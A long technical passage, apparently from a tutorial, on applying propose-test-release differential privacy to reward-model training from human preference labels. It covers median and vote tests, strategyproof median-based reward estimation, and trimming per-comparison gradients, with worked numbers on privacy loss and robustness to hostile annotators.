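Dwork and Lei's original test was even more cautious. It divides the scale into bins and counts how many ratings would have to change to push the median out of its bin. For the clustered ratings, with bins 3 points wide starting from 0, the median of 50 lies between 48 and 51, and five changes are enough to move it out. A stable median can fail this test if it lies near the edge of a bin, so the test is repeated with the bins shifted by half a width. The shifted bins give a count of only three, whereas the margin based on local sensitivity is 15. Their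 threshold is also higher, at (ln n)² + 2, or about 23 for 101 ratings. They chose it to prove results about very large datasets, where the chance of refusal approaches zero if the underlying distribution has positive density at the median and the quartiles. For a few hundred annotators, the later version is much more useful.

### Refusing, retrying or falling back

Dwork and Lei defend refusal by arguing that a highly sensitive statistic may not be informative about the data anyway. For the contested answer, a median of 15 would suggest that the annotators disliked it, when half of them rated it 85 or more. Shoham and Ligett add that releasing nothing may do less harm than releasing a value far from the truth. They also warn that the trainer needs good prior knowledge of the local sensitivity and may end up with no statistic at all.

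A refusal still uses up some privacy because the test has run on the data, so a trainer who retries with a larger τ has to count every attempt. Dwork and Lei proved that if each test and each release has a loss of ε, then J attempts that stop at the first success have a total loss of (J + 1)ε. This is less than the 2Jε that simple addition would give for more than one attempt, because only one attempt publishes anything beyond a refusal. The failure probabilities add up to Jδ. Trying τ = 1, 2 and 3 in turn would thus have a total ε of 4 and a δ of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Unrecorded attempts would break the guarantee. On the evenly split ratings, a thousand of them have about a 1% chance of producing a wrong pass.

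Refusal is awkward in model training because each of the thousands of steps needs an update, so Wang and colleagues use a version that always releases a statistic. If the test passes, the trainer publishes the robust statistic with a little noise. If it fails, the trainer publishes a second statistic, such as the mean, with noise scaled to that statistic's global sensitivity. Refusal is the special case in which the fallback noise is infinitely large.

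The privacy proof needs only a small change. When neither neighbour is stable, the usual outcome is now the fallback answer, which has its own privacy loss (ε_f, δ_f). The chance of a wrong pass adds to that loss. The total is ε = 1/b + max(ε_f, ε_r), and the trainer can use δ = δ0 + max(δ_f, δ_r).

The fallback may still not be useful. For the evenly split ratings, the mean is about 49.6, and at ε_f = 1 the Laplace noise has a scale of about 1. The trainer would get a precise estimate of the mean, but it would not be close to any annotator's rating, since none fell between 15 and 85. The mean is also the statistic that hostile annotators can move most easily, and the trainer uses it exactly when the robust statistic is fragile. For a single published figure, refusing to answer is therefore usually more honest. For one step in a long training run, a noisy and less robust update may be better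 than none, provided the fallback is rare.

### Other tests, and a version without δ

The two-case argument also works beyond medians and local sensitivity. *On Privately Estimating a Single Parameter* (Asi, Duchi and Talwar, 2025) gives a general test-and-release lemma with two requirements. The release step must be (ε, δ)-private on every dataset that meets some condition, and an (ε0, δ0)-private test must have probability at most δ0 of accepting any dataset that does not meet it. If the trainer releases only after the test accepts, the whole procedure is (ε0 + ε, e^(ε0)·δ0 + δ)-differentially private. This δ term is slightly larger than in the direct proof, with the test contributing about 2.7δ0 at ε0 = 1.

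Asi and colleagues apply the lemma to regression, including logistic regression, to which Zhou and colleagues reduced preference training under linear assumptions. Asi and colleagues' condition concerns the curvature of the loss around its minimum. Replacing one comparison can move the fitted coefficients a long way in a direction where the loss is nearly flat, but hardly at all where it curves steeply. The smallest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives measures the curvature in the flattest direction.

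To protect this eigenvalue, they bound how far one replacement can reduce it and apply the bound repeatedly until the eigenvalue reaches zero. The number of steps plays the same role as the safety margin and also changes by at most one between neighbours. They add Laplace noise to the count and subtract (1/ε)·ln(1/(2δ)), so that the curvature estimate is too high with probability at most δ. The release noise then depends on this estimate, so the trainer does not have to guess τ. Releasing all the coefficients this way is (2ε, 2δ)-differentially private, with one observation as the privacy unit. The method suits models with few features. If a linear reward model has more features than there are comparisons, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, and any stability has to come from a regularization penalty.

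All these guarantees have a δ above zero, because a test on noisy data sometimes passes by mistake. Bun and Steinke (2019) wrote that the approach inherently needs a nonzero δ. *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to remove it afterwards. With a small probability ω, the method replaces the output of an (ε, δ)-private procedure with a point drawn uniformly from the range of possible outputs. It then adds a little Laplace noise. The result is differentially private with parameter ε + ε′ and δ = 0, where ε′ is the extra privacy loss the trainer allows for this step.

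The uniform draws give every part of the range some probability on every dataset. A discrepancy as small as δ between two neighbours then amounts to moving some probability a short distance, which the Laplace noise hides. The range must be bounded, so for the median the trainer can clip the published value to between 0 and 100 and encode a refusal as −100, giving a range of −100 to 100. With δ = 10⁻⁵, ω = 1% and ε′ = 1, the formula of Lin and colleagues gives extra noise of scale 0.8, compared with 3 for the release itself. The total is ε = 3 with no δ, but one output in a hundred is a uniform draw that carries no information about the data.

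The extra noise is reasonable for a single number, but it rises steeply with the number of coordinates d. It is proportional to (δ/(2ω))^(1/d). This factor is 0.0005 at d = 1 and 0.99 at d = 1,000, where a small δ hardly reduces the noise. Reducing the factor to 0.001 for a vector of 1,000 coordinates would require a δ of about 10⁻³⁰⁰². With b = 1, the pass threshold would then be about 6,900 changes, which no dataset with 301 annotators could reach when the privacy unit is an annotator. Purification can therefore give a published median or vote count a guarantee without δ, but it helps little with the updates that train a language model.

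## Choosing what to aggregate: votes, annotators' models or gradients

In the examples so far, each annotator gave a rating and the trainer published the median. Preference labels are choices, so the trainer first has to decide which numbers to derive from them. A robust statistic can combine the votes on one comparison, the reward estimates implied by each annotator's labels, or the gradients in a training step.

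### Votes on one comparison

If a vote for the first answer counts as 1 and a vote for the second as 0, the median of an odd number of votes is the majority verdict. The privacy unit here is one vote, so two datasets are neighbours if you can get one from the other by replacing a single vote.

Replacing one vote can cut the winner's lead by two. If the lead is only one vote, this reverses the verdict, so the local sensitivity is 1. With any larger lead it is 0. The trainer can therefore propose τ = 0, and the safety margin is the number of replacements that would bring the lead down to one vote:

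Δ = (lead − 1)/2.

If the test passes with τ = 0, the trainer can publish the verdict with no noise at all, because one person's vote could not have changed it. *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (2014) presents propose-test-release in this form. The whole privacy cost then lies in the test. At b = 1 and δ0 = 10⁻⁶ the pass threshold is 13.1, which gives these results:

| Votes | Lead | Safety margin Δ | Chance of passing |
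|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5 | 2 | 0.0007% |
| 15–0 | 15 | 7 | 0.1% |
| 25–0 | 25 | 12 | 16% |
| 29–0 | 29 | 14 | 79% |
| 165–136 | 29 | 14 | 79% |
| 171–130 | 41 | 20 | 99.95% |

A unanimous panel of five passes the test about seven times in a million. A panel passes more than half the time only if the lead is at least 29 votes, which requires at least 29 members even when everyone agrees. If the answers' scores differ by 1, 73% of honest annotators choose the better answer, and a panel needs about 63 members for an expected lead of 29. Preference datasets rarely have more than a handful of votes per comparison.

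Small panels remain impractical even with a weaker privacy guarantee. For a unanimous panel of five to pass half the time, b must fall to 0.15, which gives an ε of 6.6 for a single vote. If all 301 annotators judged the same comparisons, a 165–136 split would be enough, but their 30,100 labels would cover only 100 comparisons instead of 6,020. Each annotator would also take part in 100 tests, for a total ε of 100 by simple addition.

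For a small panel, counting the votes with Laplace noise at ε = 1 and publishing whichever answer the noisy count favours works much better than propose-test-release. This gives the wrong verdict for 4% of unanimous panels of five and 30% of panels that split 3–2. Propose-test-release does so badly here because it publishes an exact verdict, which requires near certainty that no single vote mattered.

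The trainer can also create more voters. Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta (2018), in *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability*, combine the stability test with the sparse vector technique, which answers many questions while using privacy budget mainly on those that fail a test. *Privately Answering Classification Queries in the Agnostic PAC Model* (2019) describes the resulting algorithm, which trains many classifiers on samples of the private data, has them vote on each new case, and returns the majority label if the lead is large enough and a random label otherwise. Only the unstable votes use up the privacy budget. With panels of five annotators, nearly every vote would be unstable, so the technique would save almost none of the budget.

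The developer could instead split the 301 annotators into 43 groups of seven, train a reward model on each group's labels and let the 43 models vote. Replacing one annotator would change only one model. The vote would have to be at least 36 to 7, with a wider margin once the sparse vector technique adds its own noise. This approach might work for clear-cut comparisons, though nobody seems to have tried it on preference data.

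### One reward estimate per annotator

The trainer can take that idea to its limit by fitting a separate reward model to each annotator's labels and combining the models with a median. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) develops such a method for annotators who misreport their preferences to steer the model.

Averaging is vulnerable to this kind of manipulation, as an example adapted from theirs shows. Suppose answer A scores 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for caution, while answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for caution. One annotator cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and two care only about caution, with weights (0, 1). The weights add up to (1, 2), so A wins by 1.5 to 0.75. But if the first annotator labels as though caution were bad, with weights (1, −2), the total becomes (1, 0) and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Taking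 the median instead gives weights of (0, 1) in both cases, so A wins whether or not the first annotator lies.

The method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum-likelihood estimates), assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer. The trainer estimates each annotator's weights by logistic regression on that person's labels, then draws a confidence set around each estimate to allow for error. Picking one point from every annotator's set and taking the median of each weight separately gives one possible vector of group weights. The trainer chooses the policy whose worst-case reward over all such vectors is highest. This guards against choosing a policy that looks good only because the labels contain little information about it.

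A median deters exaggeration because an annotator whose weight already lies above it cannot raise it by going higher. To turn this into a guarantee about the final policy, Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the policy can adjust each feature independently. The best policy then depends only on the sign of each median weight. If the trainer knew every annotator's weights exactly, honesty would always be the best strategy. With estimated weights, an annotator can gain at most about κ·√(d/m) by lying, ignoring constants and logarithms, where m is the number of labels per annotator and κ is large if that annotator's comparisons provide little information about some policies. Annotators' choices cannot affect κ, because it depends only on the texts.

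They accept a small incentive to lie because, as they prove, any method that removes it completely can, in the worst case, achieve as little as 1/n of the best possible average reward, or 1/301 in the running example.

But medians do not encourage honesty in every setting. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies annotators who state how likely one answer is to be better and benefit when the system picks their figure as the median. An annotator with an unusual view then does better by reporting a figure closer to the middle. The resulting loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if one annotator was right every time.

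The price of the median method in accuracy is harder to pin down. The published bound on the shortfall from the best policy is roughly

√(d/n) + n·√(d/m),

with the second term also multiplied by a measure of how well the labels cover the best policy. With 301 annotators, 100 labels each and ten features, the terms are 0.18 and 95, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. Bringing the second term down to 1 would take about 900,000 labels per annotator. The factor of n probably overstates the problem. It comes from a step in the proof that adds up all the annotators' estimation errors, whereas a median never moves further than the largest error among its inputs.

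The first term has a more serious flaw. Suppose 70% of annotators give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 30% give it a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.23, so the policy with the highest average reward uses the feature as much as possible. The median is −0.1, so the median method's policy avoids it. The resulting shortfall in average reward remains even with more annotators and labels, although the bound implies that it should vanish. The proof assumes that the median approaches the mean in a large group, which is true if opinions are spread symmetrically but not in general. The median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, whether they are exaggerating or sincere, so it can override the strong preferences of an honest minority.

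The method is only theoretical so far, and Kleine Buening and colleagues do not consider privacy. It would suit annotator-level privacy well, because replacing one person's 100 labels changes just one of the 301 estimates. Bun and Steinke describe a similar approach to private mean estimation, in which an algorithm averages each subset of the data and then takes a private median of the averages.

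Reward weights have no natural bounds, so the global sensitivity of their median is infinite, but propose-test-release can still handle them. In *Differentially private sub-Gaussian location estimators*, Avella-Medina and Brunel (2019) give a private median for unbounded data that takes little longer to compute than sorting the values. Their test counts how many values would have to change to move the median itself by more than the proposed amount. In *Propose, Test, Release* (2020), they call this count a relaxed version of the breakdown point, which is based on how many values would have to change to move the median arbitrarily far.

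A private version for reward weights would need changes to the method. First, the trainer would compute a safety margin for each weight and test the smallest one. One annotator can change each margin by at most one, and therefore the smallest by at most one, so a single test covers all d weights. Second, the release noise would have to cover all the weights at once, because if each median can move by at most τ, the whole vector can move by up to τ√d.

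The third change is to the cautious choice of policy, which uses every annotator's confidence set. The widths of these sets depend on the texts but not on the labels. If the texts are public, the trainer could draw a box around the published median, as wide as the widest confidence set plus an allowance for the noise, and choose the policy with the best worst case inside the box. This would be post-processing, so it would cause no further privacy loss.

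The noise would still be too large for the developer in the running example. Suppose the 301 estimates of each weight are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With b = 1 and δ0 = 10⁻⁵, a margin of 15 requires τ = 0.1. Gaussian noise at s = 5 then has a standard deviation of 0.5·√d, or 1.6 for ten features, which would make the released weights useless because the true weights never exceed 1 in magnitude. The total ε would be about 2 for everything an annotator contributed. The standard deviation would fall to about 0.13 with the 3,603 people in Community Alignment, and to 0.1 with about 4,700 annotators.

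More features make the problem worse because they add noise and make each annotator's weights harder to estimate. With 100 features and 100 labels, some set of weights will usually fit all of an annotator's labels perfectly, in which case the maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist. A language model computes thousands of features internally, so the trainer would have to choose a handful without looking at the private labels.

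*Differentially private depth functions and their associated medians* (2021) applies propose-test-release to medians based on depth, a measure of how central a point is in a dataset. Such a median treats an annotator's weights as a whole, instead of taking the median of each weight separately. But the argument against exaggeration works one feature at a time, so it would not carry over directly.

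### Gradients in a training step

Large reward models and DPO both learn from gradients, so a trainer can apply the robust statistic there. Let z be the gap between the higher-scored and the lower-scored answer in a comparison, and let v be the gradient of that gap with respect to the model's parameters. The gradient of the logistic loss, given earlier for DPO, has the same form for a reward model:

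- −σ(−z)·v for a label that agrees,
- σ(z)·v for a label that contradicts.

The two weights move apart as the gap grows.

| Gap z | Weight if the label agrees | Weight if it contradicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 55 |

In DPO, the implicit reward gap between the two responses in every comparison is exactly 0 before the first update, so an honest label and a flipped label on the same comparison have gradients with equal norms. Dropping the gradients with the largest norms therefore cannot single out flipped labels at the start of training.

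At this stage, trimming removes comparisons according to the length of v, which depends mostly on how different the two answers are. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured this in reward models in *When Distance Distracts*. Among comparisons on which the model was equally wrong, gradients were longer when the two answers' representations, the vectors the network computes just before it assigns a score, were further apart. In RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons for reward models, reasoning comparisons had the shortest gradients on average, because a correct solution and one with a single mistake have similar representations. Safety comparisons, which often pair a refusal with a harmful answer, had representations much further apart. Early trimming may therefore remove mainly safety comparisons, regardless of their labels.

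This effect can persist after the model has learned the right ranking. At a gap of 2, a flipped label has 7.4 times the weight of an honest one that agrees with the model. But if v is ten times longer for the honest comparison, the honest gradient is still longer, and trimming removes the honest label instead of the flipped one.

A related problem is that training gives too little weight to comparisons between responses with similar representations. Xie and colleagues propose dividing each comparison's loss by the distance between the two representations and multiplying it by a running average of that distance. Their reward models improved, by over 5% in RewardBench's reasoning category. The same rescaling should make trimming depend mainly on disagreement with the model, though nobody appears to have tested rescaling and trimming together. If the texts are private, the trainer would need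 to replace the running average with a fixed constant, because the average depends on other people's comparisons.

Even with perfect rescaling, disagreement with the model is a poor sign of hostility. Suppose the model has correctly learned a gap of 2 on every comparison, and 5% of labels come from hostile annotators who always choose the worse answer. Honest annotators also choose the worse answer about 12% of the time. Hostile labels that contradict the model then make up 5% of all labels, and honest ones make up 11.3%, so trimming by disagreement would discard more than two honest labels for every hostile one.

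Removing honest dissent also makes the model overconfident. With a true gap of 2 and no hostile labels, 88% of labels favour the better answer, and the other 12% keep the model from widening the gap further. If trimming removes 10 of those 12 percentage points, the gradients from the two sides balance only at a gap of about 3.8, where the model predicts 98% agreement. As the gap widens, the gradients from dissenting labels get longer, so the trainer is more likely to drop them.

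Wang and colleagues saw a similar side effect in image classification. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits at ε = 3, dropping the longest quarter of the gradients in each batch and adding ordinary Gaussian noise. Accuracy was 87.5% with clean labels, but 90.2% when they flipped a tenth of the labels and 91.3% when they flipped a fifth. They explain that long gradients can come from corrupted examples or from honest ones that the model still gets wrong. When fewer examples are corrupted, trimming removes more of these honest ones, which the model most needs to learn from.

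### Why not take the median of every coordinate?

A trainer could take the median of each coordinate across the batch instead of ranking gradients by length. Wang and colleagues report that propose-test-release does not work well for this median in high dimensions, because the median has far greater global sensitivity than the mean.

As with ratings, the worst case is an almost even split. Suppose a batch has 255 gradients with norms of at most R, where 128 equal some vector of length R and the other 127 equal its opposite. Replacing one of the 128 can reverse the median in every coordinate, moving it by 2R, which is 255 times as far as replacing one gradient can move the mean. If the test passes by mistake, the release noise has to hide a change of that size, and in Rényi accounting such rare events can dominate the total privacy loss.

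The median also needs more noise than the mean when the test passes correctly. If the gradients all have length R and point in varied directions, with bell-shaped values in each coordinate, a safety margin of 15 requires a τ of about 0.15R. The mean's global sensitivity is 0.008R, so the median needs nearly twenty times as much noise. Finding the margin also requires sorting the batch separately for each of perhaps a billion coordinates, whereas trimming by norm requires only one length per gradient.

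The median also reduces accuracy, because it ignores anything that affects fewer than half the comparisons in a batch. A reward model stores a vector for each word or word fragment, and a comparison normally changes only the vectors for the words in its texts. If a word appears in 10% of the comparisons, at least 90% of the gradients are zero in the coordinates of that word's vector, so the median is zero and the vector is never updated. More generally, a median works well when honest values cluster around a common centre. There is no reason to expect this of gradients from different comparisons, since each has its own v.

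### A rule for choosing

The trainer should test votes only if dozens of people judge the same comparison and the aim is to publish a few exact verdicts. As a rough guide, the winning answer should typically lead by at least 30 votes. For small panels, a noisy count is better.

A median of annotators' reward estimates is worth considering if about ten known features capture what people care about, each annotator gives many more labels than there are features, and there are several thousand annotators. It protects a person's whole contribution in a single release and is the only one of these options designed to discourage strategic labelling. It is a poor choice if a minority's strong preferences should outweigh a majority's weak ones.

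In other cases, including the running example with its 301 annotators, the trainer should aggregate gradients and trim them by norm. It makes sense to trim little or nothing until the model ranks most comparisons correctly, and to rescale for the distance between answers if the texts are public. Even then, the trainer should expect to lose more honest labels than hostile ones.

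## Running one training step with a trimmed sum

Trimming gradients by norm requires few changes to ordinary private training. Wang and colleagues designed their algorithm for image classifiers, but a trainer can use it for a reward model by substituting the gradient of the logistic loss. Only the reward model's training needs noise, because everything built on the finished reward model is post-processing. Cho and Sun favour this arrangement because adding noise directly to the language model can make its answers worse than the reference model's. They instead use the private reward model to choose among the reference model's answers.

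In this section, the privacy unit is one whole comparison, so neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one comparison. Protecting all 100 labels that one annotator provides takes further work.

### The steps in order

Before training, the trainer fixes the clipping bound R, a proposed bound τ smaller than R, a starting trim level F, a noise multiplier σ, and the test parameters b and δ0. Each training step then runs as follows.

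1. **Sample.** The trainer includes each comparison in the batch independently with probability q. With 30,100 comparisons and q = 0.85%, a batch has about 256.
2. **Compute.** The trainer computes a separate gradient for each comparison in the batch.
3. **Clip.** The trainer shortens every gradient longer than R to length R, keeping its direction.
4. **Test.** The trainer computes the trimmed sum's safety margin Δ, adds Laplace noise of scale b and compares the result with the pass threshold, b·ln(1/(2δ0)).
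5. **Release.** If the noisy margin is above the threshold, the trainer drops the F longest gradients, sums the rest and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation στ to every coordinate. Otherwise the trainer sums all the gradients and adds noise with standard deviation σR.
6. **Update.** The trainer multiplies the noisy sum by the learning rate and subtracts it from the model's parameters.
7. **Adjust F.** The trainer raises F after a failed test and lowers it after a pass.

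The pseudocode has a single learning rate, but the convergence proof multiplies it by (B − F)/B after a failed test, because the full sum contains more gradients than the trimmed sum. With B = 256 and F = 64, the reduced rate is three quarters of the usual one.

Testing the full sum would be pointless because its local sensitivity is never small. Adding a comparison with a gradient of length R always changes the sum by R.

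Other robust methods trim differently. In *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), the server sorts the clipped updates separately in each coordinate and drops the largest and smallest values. This rule can remove some coordinates of a hostile update that has ordinary length but points the wrong way, whereas trimming by norm leaves that update untouched. But trimming by norm makes the safety margin very easy to compute.

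### The test is a count of long gradients

Sort the gradients in a batch by norm, so that g₍₁₎ is the shortest and g₍B₎ the longest. Theorem 5.1 of Wang and colleagues gives the largest local sensitivity that the trimmed sum can have after r additions or removals:

- ‖g₍B−F+1+r₎‖ if r ≤ F − 1,
- the global sensitivity, here R, if r ≥ F.

The case r = 0 shows why. If someone adds a comparison with a very long gradient, the trainer drops it, but it takes one of the F places among the dropped gradients, so the shortest gradient previously dropped, g₍B−F+1₎, returns to the sum. No other single addition or removal changes the sum by more. Each further long gradient moves the boundary up by one place. After F of them, all the original gradients are back in the sum, and the next addition can bring in one of length R.

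The theorem has a simpler form. Let L be the number of gradients in the batch that are longer than τ. These are the last L in sorted order, so the local sensitivity first exceeds τ when the boundary reaches g₍B−L+1₎. That takes F − L additions, and therefore

Δ = max(0, F − L).

For example, suppose six gradients have norms 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, with F = 3 and τ = 0.5. The local sensitivity is 0.4, and adding one long gradient raises it to 0.7, above τ, so the margin is 1. The formula also gives 3 − 2 = 1.

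The test is therefore a noisy count of long gradients. It does not depend on the batch size, which is useful because random sampling makes that size vary. It also works if neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a comparison, since a replacement changes L by at most one. Under this definition, the release needs twice the noise, because a replacement can swap one gradient for its opposite. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the corresponding bound of 2R for an ordinary clipped sum.

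The margin can never exceed F, so F has to exceed the pass threshold for the test to pass regularly. With b = 1 and δ0 = 10⁻⁸, the threshold is 17.7. At F = 64, a quarter of a batch of 256, the chance of passing falls steeply as L rises from 44 to 50:

| Gradients longer than τ (L) | Safety margin Δ | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 99.9% |
| 44 | 20 | 95% |
| 46 | 18 | 62% |
| 47 | 17 | 24% |
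| 50 | 14 | 1.2% |
| 64 or more | 0 | 0.000001% |

### A batch that passes and a batch that fails

The length of a comparison's gradient depends partly on the length of v, the gradient of the gap between the two answers' scores. The examples here assume that the trainer divides each comparison's gradient by the length of its v. The gradient's length is then the probability that the model gave to the answer the annotator did not choose. This probability is between 0 and 1, so clipping at R = 1 never shortens a gradient.

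Xie and colleagues considered this exact rescaling impractical because it takes extra computation, so they used the distance between the answers' representations instead. A private trainer already computes each comparison's gradient separately, so finding its exact length takes almost no extra computation. That length also doesn't depend on anyone else's data. But Xie and colleagues' method includes a running average that keeps the overall scale steady, and when they removed it, the average RewardBench score fell to 67.8, below the 72.3 of unmodified training. Exact rescaling without a running average might have the same problem.

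In the earlier case, the model has correctly learned a gap of 2, and 5% of labels are hostile. In a batch of 256, about 13 hostile labels and 29 honest ones contradict the model. Their gradients have length 0.88, and the other 214 have length 0.12. With τ = 0.5 and F = 64, L is 42 and the margin is 22, so the test passes 99.3% of the time. The trainer drops the 42 longer gradients and 22 others, then sums the remaining 192. At σ = 1.1, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.55.

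Now suppose the true gap is only 1. About 65 honest labels contradict the model, along with the 13 hostile ones, and each produces a gradient of length 0.73. L is 78, the margin is 0, and the test fails in all but one of 100 million attempts. The trainer sums all 256 gradients, including the hostile ones, and adds twice as much noise. The share of hostile labels is the same as before, but the test fails on this batch because the honest annotators disagree more often.

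At τ = 0.5, L is the number of labels in the batch that the model disagrees with. The test is more likely to pass than fail only if the model agrees with at least 210 of the 256 labels, or 82%. That level of agreement is hard to reach on preference data. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, even the model trained without privacy ranked only 64.8% of test comparisons correctly, which would put L at about 90.

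The count formula also suggests a simpler method. *Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) mentions an earlier rule that keeps a gradient if it is shorter than a fixed bound and drops it otherwise. With τ as the bound, adding or removing a comparison changes the sum by at most τ, so the trainer can add noise στ on every batch without a test. In the passing batch above, this rule would keep all 214 short gradients, while the trimmed sum keeps 192 of them.

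The test lets the trainer switch to the full sum when too many gradients are long, but low noise is possible without it. In the failing batch, the simple rule would discard all 78 dissenting gradients, 65 of them honest. Wang and colleagues chose the full sum as the fallback to avoid this kind of loss. However, the full sum also lets hostile gradients through, so attackers may try to make the test fail.

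### Clipping can defeat the test

Clipping normally helps private training, but it can make the test useless here because every gradient it shortens ends up with length R, which is above τ, and so adds one to L.

Bu and colleagues found that private training of large models often worked best with a very small R, such as 0.1 for the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Clipping shortened every gradient at every step in GPT-2 text generation, and between 20% and 60% of gradients on average in three text-classification tasks. Even 20% of a batch of 256 is 51 gradients, which leaves a margin of at most 13 at F = 64 and a 0.4% chance of passing.

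Their own method, automatic clipping, is no more compatible. It divides each gradient by its norm plus 0.01, so nearly all gradients end up with a length close to 1. At τ = 0.5, any gradient with an original norm above 0.01 would count as long.

The trainer therefore needs an R that few gradients reach, and a τ below R that most gradients also stay under. The fallback noise grows in proportion to R, and a larger R can also disrupt training. Bu and colleagues report that an image classifier's accuracy fell from 45% to 31% when R doubled, and to 0.1% when it quadrupled. Part of this drop occurs because, when most gradients are clipped, doubling R in plain gradient descent has much the same effect as doubling the learning rate. A trainer who raises R should therefore also try a lower learning rate.

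People who train models with differential privacy still use a wide range of clipping bounds. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) compared training with and without noise on sentiment classification, at bounds of 0.1, 1 and 10. Noise slowed learning at every bound, most of all around the first 50 to 100 steps. Lower noise would therefore help most early in training, but the test is unlikely to pass then. A new reward model gives both answers nearly the same score, so about half the rescaled gradients are slightly longer than 0.5, and L would be about 128 at τ = 0.5.

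### Choosing τ, F, b and δ0

A lower τ reduces the noise after a pass but makes passes rarer. The test also uses up privacy, so the trainer needs a larger σ to compensate. On handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues used R = 1, τ = 0.5 and σ = 1.1. For a version without the test, they chose σ = 0.7 so that both would lose the same amount of privacy per step. The noise was therefore 0.55 after a pass and 1.1 after a failure, compared with 0.7 without the test.

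With these figures, the test lowers the average noise variance only if it passes on at least 79% of steps. If τ is above 0.64, a step that passes still gets more noise than it would without the test. The failing batch above had dissenting gradients of length 0.73, so at F = 64 no choice of τ could both let it pass and reduce the noise.

Raising F would make the test pass. At F = 100 the margin would be 22 again, but the trainer would drop 39% of the batch, including all 65 honest dissenters. F also has to be large enough for the expected attack. If 5% of labels are hostile, a batch of 256 contains about 13 hostile labels on average and rarely more than 24. If all 24 had long gradients, F would have to be at least 42 for the test to pass more often than not, even if every honest gradient were short. The convergence proof assumes that F is less than half the batch and that the loss is strongly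 convex, with a single bowl-shaped minimum. A neural reward model's loss is not strongly convex.

Larger batches help because the threshold stays at 17.7 while F can grow. If F is a quarter of the batch, the test can tolerate long gradients in 18% of a batch of 256 and 23% of a batch of 1,024. With a batch of 32, F would be 8 and the test would almost never pass.

A larger scale b makes the test more private but less tolerant of long gradients. Halving b to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 8.9 and lets the test pass with up to 55 long gradients, but it doubles the ε of a single test from 1 to 2, before any reduction for random sampling. Doubling b to 2 lowers ε to 0.5 but allows only 28 long gradients. Making δ0 ten times smaller has a much smaller effect, raising the threshold by only 2.3b. That increase is worthwhile because the test has thousands of chances to pass by mistake during a training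 run.

Every trial on the private labels uses up privacy, so training with several settings to find the best one uses up more than training once. Bu and colleagues note that most experimenters ignore this extra privacy loss.

*Generalized PTR* (Redberg, Zhu and Wang, 2023) describes a way to limit the privacy loss from trying many settings. The trainer tries randomly chosen settings, stops after a random number of trials, and keeps the model that scores best on public data. The total ε is then about three times that of one trial, however many settings are on the list. But with ten settings and the suggested stopping rule, the method takes about 100 full training runs on average. For a total δ of 10⁻⁵, each run would need a δ of about 10⁻¹⁷.

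A more efficient option is to use some of the privacy budget to measure the data once. *Differentially Private Inference for Longitudinal Linear Regression* (2026) does this for a trimmed mean of users' data. Its algorithm repeatedly halves a radius, takes a noisy count of the users inside it, and returns to the previous radius when too few remain. A trainer could choose τ similarly, from noisy counts of gradients below R/2, R/4 and so on, with each count using some of the privacy budget.

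For most developers, the best approach is probably to choose all the settings without using the private labels. They can train the same base model on a public preference dataset such as HH-RLHF, record the gradient norms at several stages, base the settings on those norms, and keep the settings fixed for the private run.

### Publishing the margin and adjusting F

The privacy analysis assumes that an observer sees the noisy margin at every step. Wang and colleagues publish it because a trainer who cannot see it cannot tell whether the tests are passing or just wasting privacy budget. They also tried to prove a smaller privacy loss for a version that keeps the margin secret, but they got a larger bound. The actual loss cannot be larger, since discarding part of a private output is post-processing, but they did not prove that it is smaller.

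Hiding a test can also lead to accounting mistakes. In *Revisiting Privacy Amplification by Subsampling in Selective Release DPSGD*, Huang (2026) found one in the privacy analysis of an earlier method, which keeps an update only if a noisy check suggests it improved the model. The analysis counted only accepted updates and assumed that each example had the usual probability q of being in an accepted batch. But acceptance depends on the data, so an example that makes acceptance more likely appears in an accepted batch with probability greater than q. Wang and colleagues avoid this by counting every release and every test, passed or failed.

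The trainer can use the noisy margin to set F for the next step without further privacy loss, because the analysis already covers that margin and setting F this way is also post-processing. Using the exact margin or the exact value of L would cause further privacy loss.

The paper gives two opposite rules for this adjustment. The main text and the pseudocode raise F after a failed test and lower it after a pass, while the appendix on experimental settings does the reverse, in steps of 2% of the batch. It is unclear which rule the experiments used. The pseudocode's rule is the one to follow, because raising F after a failure makes the next test more likely to pass. Under the appendix's rule, each failure would make another more likely, and each pass would increase the trimming until none of the batch was left.

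If the pseudocode's rule raises and lowers F by the same amount, F settles where the test passes about half the time, well short of the 79% needed in the handwritten-digit setting. In the long run the upward and downward moves balance, so the pass rate is u/(u + d), where u is the rise after a failure and d is the fall after a pass. Raising F by nine after a failure and lowering it by one after a pass would give a pass rate of about 90%, provided F stays within its limits.

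Those limits matter because the rule treats every failed test as a sign of corruption, whereas the fallback to the full sum assumes that long gradients are mostly honest and worth keeping. If honest disagreement makes the test fail, the rule will keep raising F until the trainer is discarding most of that disagreement. The trainer should therefore set a maximum for F in advance and accept the noisier full sum if the test still fails at that maximum.

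## Adding up the privacy loss over a training run

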